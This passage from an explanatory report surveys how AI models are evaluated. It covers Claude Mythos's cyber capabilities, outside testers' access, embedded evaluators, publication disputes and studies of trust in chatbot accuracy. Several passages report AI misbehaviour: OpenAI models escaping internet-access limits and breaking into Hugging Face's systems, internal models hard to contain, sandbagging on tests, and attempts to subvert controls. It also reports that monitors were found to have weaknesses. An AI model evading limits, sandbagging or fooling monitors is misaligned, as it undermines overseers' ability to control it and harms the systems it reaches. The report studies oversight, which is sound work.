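Biologists can check whether the enzyme system exists by examining the DNA. The Copenhagen work makes its existence more likely, if the two groups found it separately. But the announcement attracted attention because AI agents had supposedly made the discovery largely by themselves. Other biologists cannot confirm that from the DNA. They would need the agents' full records and everything the staff had told the agents.

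### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected partners because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, and promised $100 million in usage credits for the partners and others to secure their systems with it. It also published a 244-page system card, its first for a model it was not selling to the public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

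Some commentators repeated Anthropic's figures with little analysis, and critics accused them of treating advertising as fact. One figure was a 72% success rate on a test of exploiting flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's previous model. The test left out some of the browser's defences, and nearly all the successes relied on two flaws that Firefox's developers had since fixed. When Anthropic excluded those two flaws, the rate of complete successes fell to 4.4%. Anthropic had reported all of this itself, but the 72% figure was repeated more widely.

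The critics also suspected Anthropic of building excitement before selling shares to the public. Their opponents answered that companies seldom sell software to businesses by calling it dangerous and listing the mistakes they made in training it. Arguing about motives could not settle how capable the model was.

The British government's institute, AISI, could do more because it had early access and had run the same kinds of test on other models since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood explains. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated attack on a company's network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus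 4.6, the next best model.

AISI, which has no product to sell, called this "a step up over previous frontier models", and that supported Anthropic's claim to have made a large advance. But there were only ten attempts, so the Wilson interval (see Section 1) for the success rate runs from 11% to 60%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts the following month. The interval for that result is 31% to 83%, so the increase could be chance. The newer version also finished a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

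The tests did not confirm the more frightening claims about Mythos, because AISI could not tell whether it would succeed against well-defended systems, as Quinn stresses in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* According to Epoch AI, which compiled the public evidence, sceptics also noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on several security benchmarks and was released without causing a disaster. This is evidence against Mythos being uniquely powerful, but weaker evidence that such models are safe to release, because companies can add safeguards and repair flaws before attackers use them.

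Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5.1, a closely related model, in September 2026. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that the company describes Fable 5.1 and the restricted Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards. The public version refuses high-risk security requests or passes them to another model, so customers can test how well it writes or reasons but can't readily test the abilities that worried Anthropic.

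### The models that Axios described in November

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

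Outsiders have some reason to believe that the companies have stronger models than they release. OpenAI's October proofs came from such a model, and mathematicians can read them. Outsiders have no comparable evidence for the claim about control. They don't know what the models did, how often they did it or what their instructions were, so they can't distinguish a model that evades its restrictions once in ten thousand attempts from one that does so every day.

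The employees' fears still deserve more attention than an advertisement would. The employees have seen more than anyone outside their companies, and a warning that a model may be unfit for sale does not obviously help their employers sell it. But staff at one company may share assumptions, and some may have heard about the tests second-hand. Evaluators embedded in the companies could provide a better check.

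### Can anyone trust a claim about a secret model?

A sceptic could argue that claims about models the public cannot use are worthless, because a company can publish its best results and hide its failures, and no customer can discover that the model performs worse than claimed. OpenAI's o3 partly supports this argument. The version released to customers scored far lower on FrontierMath than the version OpenAI had announced (see Section 6), so anyone planning to rely on the product would have expected too much.

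The argument goes too far if it is applied to everything an unreleased model produces. A valid proof is still valid even if nobody outside OpenAI ever uses the model that wrote it. GPT-2 turned out to write as well as OpenAI had said. AISI confirmed that Mythos was better than earlier models while the public still had no access to it.

A company can also be right to withhold a model before it knows how dangerous the model is. Willison, who had no access to Mythos, found the security risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams time to prepare. That view is sensible if waiting does little harm and a mistake could do a lot. It supports waiting, but someone who accepts it can still doubt that a model is as powerful as its maker believes, just as one could defend OpenAI's caution in 2019 without believing that GPT-2 would flood the internet with lies.

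A company can also keep a model private and still report its failures. OpenAI released no weights when it disclosed that it had tried 4,000 problems, and it could have given the equivalent figure in August. Outsiders can even set the test themselves. The First Proof mathematicians did not use OpenAI's model, but they wrote ten problems, kept the answers off the internet, and knew enough to mark the solutions they received.

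## Who gets to test AI systems, and on what terms, 2022 to 2026

The mathematicians who ran First Proof could test a private OpenAI model because they only needed to read its proofs. Most tests need more access. To find out whether a model would help someone make a weapon, or whether it deceives the people who train it, a tester has to use the model, often a version that customers can't buy. The developer decides who gets that version and what they may publish about it. Anyone can test a product already on sale, but they have to pay for the computing and may break the company's rules.

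### Asking a model questions and looking inside it

Most outside testers have query access, which means they send requests to a model over the internet and read its answers. They can count how many tax questions a chatbot gets right this way, but they learn little about why it answered as it did, or whether it behaved well only because the requests looked like a test. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work that found query access inadequate for many rigorous audits.

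A company can give testers access to more of a model in stages. It can provide a version without safeguards, so that refusals don't hide dangerous abilities, and it can show testers the model's written chain of thought. It can also share training checkpoints, or the weights, which let researchers study what happens inside the model as it runs. Before launching GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave testers early checkpoints and, for cybersecurity and biology, versions with fewer safeguards. Several organisations could also read the chain of thought, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). This helped them look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly because it has detected that it is being tested.

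A tester with all of this could still miss risks that depend on how the company uses the model. Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers, makes this argument in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before its release. But a model can do damage inside the company long before then, and how much damage depends partly on the company's monitoring. Testing the finished product could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI models, during internal testing, got around limits on their internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

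### Rules, money and time

A researcher who wants to learn whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent has to ask it. Companies' terms of service generally forbid such requests, and companies can close the accounts of people who make them. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Some researchers have therefore called for a safe harbour, a commitment by companies not to sue or ban people who test their products in good faith. Deciding who qualifies is difficult, since a criminal can also claim to be doing research.

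Even with permission, the computing needed to test an AI system is expensive. ARC Prize spent $26,000 on one run of GPT-6 Astra with its standard harness (see Section 6). Doing five runs to see how much the score varies would cost $130,000 for one model on one benchmark. Adan and colleagues cite a United Nations figure that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have enough computing power for their work.

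Some experiments are impractical for nearly everyone outside the largest companies. In 2025, OpenAI tested whether a criminal could retrain its downloadable gpt-oss models to make them dangerous. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results. It changed the experiment after their comments and explained why it had rejected some of their recommendations. The review was a useful check, but the reviewers were still judging data that OpenAI had produced.

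Testers also run short of time. METR had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models before their 2025 release, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*. METR expected that the models would have scored higher if it had put more effort into drawing out their abilities. A rushed test therefore tends to make a model look weaker than it is, and when the test is for dangerous abilities, the model looks safer than it is. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

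Many testers also depend on the developers for money. OpenAI said in 2025 that it offered all its outside assessors compensation, either as payment or as free use of its models, and that the amount never depended on the results. Some assessors decline the compensation. Keeping the amount independent of the results prevents the most direct kind of bribery, but a small firm that depends on such contracts still has a reason to please the developer so that it gets the next one.

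Philanthropy is an alternative for a few groups. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR could then work inside Anthropic without payment, although it accepted free use of the company's models.

### What companies report and what outsiders study

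These obstacles matter less for some subjects than for others. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) compared 186 reports that developers released alongside new models with 248 later sources, most of them outside studies and leaderboards. They looked for seven social impacts and scored the detail of each report from 0 to 3. A 0 meant no mention of an evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a result with little explanation, and 3 enough detail to understand the result properly.

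The table shows the average scores of the developers' release reports. The first column of figures combines the paper's quarterly averages, weighted by the number of models in each quarter.

| Subject | All 186 reports | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, violent or otherwise sensitive content | 0.91 | 2.00 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 0.72 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
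| Bias and stereotypes | 0.70 | 2.00 | 1.47 | 1.22 |
| Environmental costs | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Financial costs | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Privacy | 0.28 | 1.27 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

Reuel and colleagues report an average score of 0.77 for developers' evaluations and 2.64 for outside ones. Some of that gap probably comes from the method. The researchers searched for outside studies subject by subject, so a paper on bias could score well without losing points for leaving out electricity, while a release report got a zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully someone described a test, so a bad test could score well if it was described in detail.

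The decline in reporting over time is harder to dismiss. Environmental reporting fell from an average of 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later, though the earlier figure covers only four models. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest. Reuel's team interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One said that companies kept quiet about the environment because they "don't want to make themselves look bad", and another called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Reporting on bias and sensitive content did recover in the last quarter of the study.

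Outsiders can test a released model for bias with only query access, and have done so many times, but they can't discover where the training data came from, what the training cost or who labelled the examples. To estimate the environmental damage, they need to know how much computing power the developer used and where its data centres are, and some computing suppliers won't even reveal the postcode. Only 8% of the release reports covered the labour of data workers, and outsiders had published almost nothing about it. More independent testing would do little to fill that gap unless companies disclosed more.

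Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that publish unflattering results in good faith. The safe harbour that researchers want would instead protect them from the companies. One interviewee thought disclosure would need legislation, and another said companies run such evaluations when doing so helps sell a product or "if regulation forces us".

### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

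Government institutes can also lack control over the tests they take part in. In 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international test of AI agents. Its researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test material into Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Singapore and Britain led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running any of the models.

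Adan and colleagues use the case to distinguish two kinds of control. Design authority is the power to decide what to test and how to score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing, data, money and model access needed to run the test. An institute with only design authority might write a test of whether a model helps Kiswahili-speaking fraudsters, but have to ask someone in London or Singapore to rerun it whenever a new version of the model comes out.

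The researchers studied twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025 and sorted them into three groups. In the first, Africans supplied data, labour or some of the tasks for tests that others controlled. In the second, they led the design of the tests but relied on others for the means to run them. AfroBench, a benchmark for African languages, is an example. In the third, which includes the South African company Lelapa AI, they designed and ran the tests but had too few resources to expand or continue them. No project that had authority only over design achieved more than partial independence.

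That last result is partly true by definition, because an evaluator that borrows its computing and access can't fully meet the researchers' conditions for independence (see Section 1). Their rules for grants and credits are more informative. The researchers count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder can't take it back at will during the funded period. They count free credits as only partly the evaluator's own, because the supplier can withdraw them at will.

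Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by the international network of government institutes, most of whose members represent rich countries. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. One member, the EU AI Office, ran tests that others had designed, which is the reverse of Kenya's position. This suggests that both African poverty and the way the network divides the work matter. But the evidence comes from published documents, and the lack of a record of Kenya running the models doesn't prove that it couldn't have.

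### From government institutes to embedded evaluators

Britain and the United States announced their government testing institutes in November 2023. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* says the company was among the first to sign voluntary agreements with both. An institute can do valuable work under such agreements, as AISI's tests of Claude Mythos showed, but it depends on the company to provide the model.

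Private testers worked under contract. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the two government institutes had tested early and near-final versions of o3. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with private testers. One required testers to get written approval before publishing anything and treated all results from unreleased models as confidential. Another let researchers publish results from the public version without approval. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, which gave it influence over material that was not confidential.

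Cuts to an evaluation before publication could have little effect in practice. After METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR said it had removed details of a safety checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. Sato said that none of these cuts had changed METR's conclusions or tone. That same year, Anthropic gave METR internal documents and interviews with key employees for a review of one of its risk reports.

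AI companies then began letting outside testers work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two pilots. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

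In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised outsiders "employee-like access". On 18 September, Anthropic announced Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI arm is called Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Together that is at least $400 million a year, far more than METR had raised.

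Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic would pay it directly for its work. Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither existed yet. That day, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it evaluates. Accenture doesn't meet that standard. It is too large to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial interest in the success of a product it uses so widely.

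### The October dispute over publication

Anthropic and OpenAI invited outside evaluators in before agreeing what they could publish. In September, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings without editing by the company, and OpenAI said much the same. On 13 October, Reuters reported, citing two people who knew about the talks, that until at least 5 October both companies had been seeking strict control over publication (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

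Anthropic and OpenAI both feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. Negotiators discussed having company employees watch the evaluators and banning evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but would usually remove secret details and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts.

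In the September letter, AI Evaluator Forum signatories had said they wanted full editorial control and freedom to describe their methods, findings, the access they got and the terms they had accepted. They also wanted companies to use several evaluators and let them disclose disagreements with one another and with company staff.

Companies' fear of losing secrets is reasonable, because someone who has read their training records could save a competitor months of work. But the company also decides what counts as secret, and some secrets are embarrassing, such as a flaw in the system that monitors its agents. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies have a narrow right to remove sensitive information from reports, and that evaluators say whether each removal affects their conclusions. They also suggest waiting periods before an evaluator can take a job with a rival, which would address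 leaks without removing anything from the report.

Besides confidentiality, companies want time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. OpenAI included this in its September principles for assessors, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly give software companies the same kind of delay, so that criminals don't learn about a flaw before users have the fix. A delay can serve that purpose if it has a fixed end, but without one a company could bury the finding.

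### What the agreements allow

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and office space. Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish.

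On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The table compares the terms. "Alignment" here means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intended.

| Evaluator | Work and access | Payment | Right to publish | Company's power over the report |
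|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Attacks on new models, alignment tests, tests of safeguards | Anthropic pays | More limited than METR's | Anthropic approves reports from new partners |
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | None, but free model use | Yes, with no company veto | Can remove non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Offered to all assessors under OpenAI's 2025 policy | Two reports | Can remove confidential information, and must confirm anything learned only from employees |
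| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints and records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | As for Apollo | Yes | Can remove confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests | None, but OpenAI covers computing | Yes, except results on internal-only models | Can ask to remove non-public information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | As for Apollo | Some findings, as the work progresses | Can remove confidential information and ask for a delay |

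Few people outside OpenAI thought this amounted to employee-like access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before any serious conversation.

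OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that the company expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. He considered Goodfire's role close to ordinary contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

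Some of the restrictions come with useful safeguards. OpenAI can't remove a finding from Apollo Research's reports just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo's team, Apollo can report the refusal. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and OpenAI's answers. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see findings that aren't made public.

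The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more troubling. These are the models that alarmed employees in November, and Transluce will have access to at least one of them. But its report will cover only models that readers could already have tested in some form.

Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. According to Adan and colleagues, under AEF-1 evaluators should have at least open-ended query access, and preferably access to a model's internals. They should also have enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time to be thorough, and control over their scope, methods and presentation. If every embedded evaluator reported against the same list, readers could quickly see which conditions a company had refused.

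### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's work at Anthropic shows what a relatively generous agreement can produce. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and AI use. METR's resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the estimate in Section 6 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate.

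METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a serious reason in a study of how to build AI faster. Without that evidence, though, readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

They have some reason to check it. Bot Mutiny reports that one measure, based on benchmark scores, was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. AP (2026) reported the doubling and called METR an independent monitoring group. METR took no payment and decided its own conclusions, but it couldn't control how much of the evidence readers saw.

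Even so, the access gave the public new information. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two and described that figure as more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a value of 1.97 for one leading indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

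The public statement was literally consistent with 1.97, but a reader would probably have imagined a lower number. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for saying so.

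### Why access is not yet evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) takes up the question of how to get useful results from the access that companies have promised. A desk at Anthropic lets an evaluator collect evidence, but someone still has to decide what to look for and what would count as a bad result. Suppose an evaluator reads n records of AI agents at work and finds no attempt to evade the company's controls. If the true share of records with such an attempt is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this happening is roughly

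p ≈ 3/n

If an evaluator finds no attempts in 3,000 records, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If the company's agents complete a million tasks a day, that would mean up to 1,000 attempts a day. This limit holds only if the evaluator picked the records at random and would have recognised an attempt on reading it. If the company picked them, the evaluator might learn nothing about the rest.

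Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take specific safety claims by the developer and try to prove them wrong. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this plan. One claim it will test is that models haven't tried to subvert the company's controls during internal use, which a single clear case would refute. Apollo warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

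Others doubt whether the field is ready. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported questions about both the science and the evaluators' independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. A weak test labelled independent might do harm by making a company's claim look confirmed.

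### What companies do with the findings

Stephen Casper and three colleagues studied whether companies act on what outsiders discover. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, they collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations. The reports dated from March 2023 to August 2026 and contained 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

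Most of these findings gave companies nothing urgent to fix. The researchers classed 211 as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that could be a safety hazard by the companies' own published standards. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk, and they found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of the 179 (86.0%). Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

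A company counted as responding only if it publicly documented a particular remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and linked it explicitly to the finding. The 154 cases without a documented response (86%) could therefore include some where the company quietly repaired the flaw the next day, announced the repair without crediting the outsiders, or replaced the model with a safer one. If we take the 25 documented responses at face value, the share of findings that companies ignored could be anywhere from zero to 86%.

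Companies sometimes have good reason not to disclose how they fixed a flaw, because the details can help attackers find similar ones. But OpenAI published a list of the gpt-oss recommendations it had accepted and rejected, which shows that a company can document its response if it chooses to. Casper's study is best read as a measure of how much the public can verify, which is very little.

Other industries leave less of this to the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors work on site in nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but their powers are very different. A bank can't refuse to admit its examiners, and the regulator can order it to change its practices. American meat inspectors can stop a production line. METR works at Anthropic at the company's invitation and can't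 stop anything.

Older industries don't always come out ahead in this comparison. American bank examiners' reports are confidential, so the public learned more from METR's redacted study than it usually does from a bank examination. Meat inspectors know what they are looking for, while AI evaluators are still working out how to detect a model that hides its intentions. Legal powers would give evaluators access but wouldn't solve that problem.

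The Belfer researchers recommend formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on these industries. Charnock's team, which also included Casper, wants companies to adopt much of this voluntarily at first. Evaluators would work inside the companies continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. Unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and later, in serious cases, to a government agency. After each report, the company would publish which recommendations it intended to follow and its plan for following them, then report on its progress. Some laws now require some outside assessment, as Section 9 describes.

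## What users, buyers, investors and lawmakers have to go on

Few of the people who depend on AI systems read evaluation reports. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine sees the answer and may remember how earlier answers turned out. A company choosing software gets a sales presentation that includes some percentages, and a legislator hears from the industry and its critics. Experiments have measured how users react to claims about accuracy, and outside testers have measured how often some popular chatbots are wrong. The effects on investment and lawmaking are harder to measure, so the evidence there is mostly individual cases and arguments.

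### How people respond to an accuracy figure

In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 Americans to predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates. For each date, participants read about the two people and guessed whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a computer model's prediction and could change their guess. Some participants were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the people in an earlier test. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the stated accuracy could explain a difference in how often the groups followed the model.

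*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that people followed a model slightly more when its stated accuracy was high. People who saw no accuracy figure agreed with the model in about 75% of their final answers. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference, while 90% or 95% raised agreement to about 80%.

Halfway through, the researchers told participants how well they and the model had done. The model had been right 80% of the time, regardless of the accuracy figure participants had read at the start. After that, the stated figure still influenced them, but less. In a second experiment, the model got only 55% of the early predictions right, and once participants learned this, the stated figure had almost no effect. A 10-cent bonus for each correct answer made no significant difference, though Yin and colleagues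 warn that a doctor making a life-or-death decision might behave differently.

An accuracy claim therefore seems to matter most before people have evidence of their own. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's stated accuracy and observed accuracy both generally had more influence on whether people followed it than the confidence levels shown with its predictions.

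Understanding an accuracy figure doesn't guarantee that people use it well. Gaole He and colleagues gave 281 people a loan prediction task and advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. Explaining the 75% to some participants with familiar analogies did not help them judge when to follow the advice. Many participants overruled the system when they should have followed it, probably because they overestimated their own skill. A second study with 248 people had the same result.

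Chatbots can argue for their answers, which may make those answers more persuasive than a bare prediction. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people hard questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Students in a trial run got only 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. For some participants, the assistant argued for the correct answer in the first four conversations. For others, it argued for the wrong answer in all five.

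When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and the researchers concluded that an assistant's record did not affect its influence. In another of their experiments, people followed AI advisers more often than human ones (83% versus 65%).

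Jones and colleagues had instructed the unhelpful assistant to mislead people, and commercial chatbots are right far more often than it was. The questions were also so hard that participants had little chance of spotting a mistake. But people often ask chatbots questions this hard, and many never find out whether the answer was right.

Relying on an imperfect system can still be a good idea. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors gave 736 answers to medical cases, first alone and then with help from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was right and the model was wrong, the doctor gave up the correct answer about 35% of the time, but the model corrected nearly five mistakes for every one it caused. A hospital that looked only at the mistakes the model caused would have rejected a tool that improved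 accuracy overall.

### Chatbots on voting and the news

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, 21% of adults said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026). The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on the practical details of voting. NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) that 14% of the answers in October were wrong or outdated. The share was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

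Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. That objection is fair in principle, since voters use the website or the app, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

Suppose a voter asks five questions, about the registration deadline, the polling place, its opening hours, identification and postal ballots. If each answer has a 14% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong answer is

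1 − 0.86⁵ ≈ 53%

Errors probably cluster in certain states and topics, so the error rate for a typical voter may be lower. A single rate also gives the same weight to a wrong deadline, which can prevent someone from voting, as to an old telephone number. Even so, voters usually learn of such mistakes too late to fix them.

Chatbots did better on the news in a larger test. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions. Researchers wrote 150 questions a day for 14 days in February 2026, using that day's BBC reports from six regional services. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%. A company could have truthfully advertised any of these figures.

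But people who asked in Hindi got worse answers. Average accuracy was 79.3% for the Hindi service and between 88.9% and 91.3% for the other five. The chatbots often failed to find the Hindi article and answered from an English page on the same subject, though they could read Hindi well enough. Asked what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian, one chatbot found an industry website's figure of 10 to 12% and answered 10%, while the figure in the BBC Hindi article was 7%.

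Accuracy fell much further when a question contained a mistake, such as a quotation attributed to the wrong person. Four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. With a false detail added, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%. A model could notice the mistake and still answer wrongly. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but answered only 55% of the questions correctly. The researchers ran this test for four days on the American and Canadian questions. If they used all 25 questions each day, the Wilson confidence interval for GPT-5's score is about 13% to 28%, so chance cannot explain the drop.

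The main scores probably overstate the chatbots' accuracy, because real users don't supply a list of possible answers. When Stanford HAI's researchers removed the options, accuracy fell by 16 to 17%. They also sent every question from the United States, which may have made the chatbots favour English sources. Some companies respect the BBC's ban on collecting its articles, so their chatbots were at a disadvantage to a rival that ignored it.

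### False claims to buyers and investors

Workado sold a tool to detect whether a person or an AI system had written a text, and advertised it as 98% accurate. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, said independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general writing, little better than a coin toss. The commission said the underlying model worked well only on academic writing, although Workado had said it was trained on a wider range of material, including blog posts.

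The difference would have mattered a great deal to an editor who used the tool to screen articles. Suppose 10 out of 100 articles come from an AI system, and the tool is equally accurate for both kinds of text. The chance that a flagged article really came from AI would be

at 98% accuracy: (0.1 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.02) ≈ 84%

at 53% accuracy: (0.1 × 0.53) / (0.1 × 0.53 + 0.9 × 0.47) ≈ 11%

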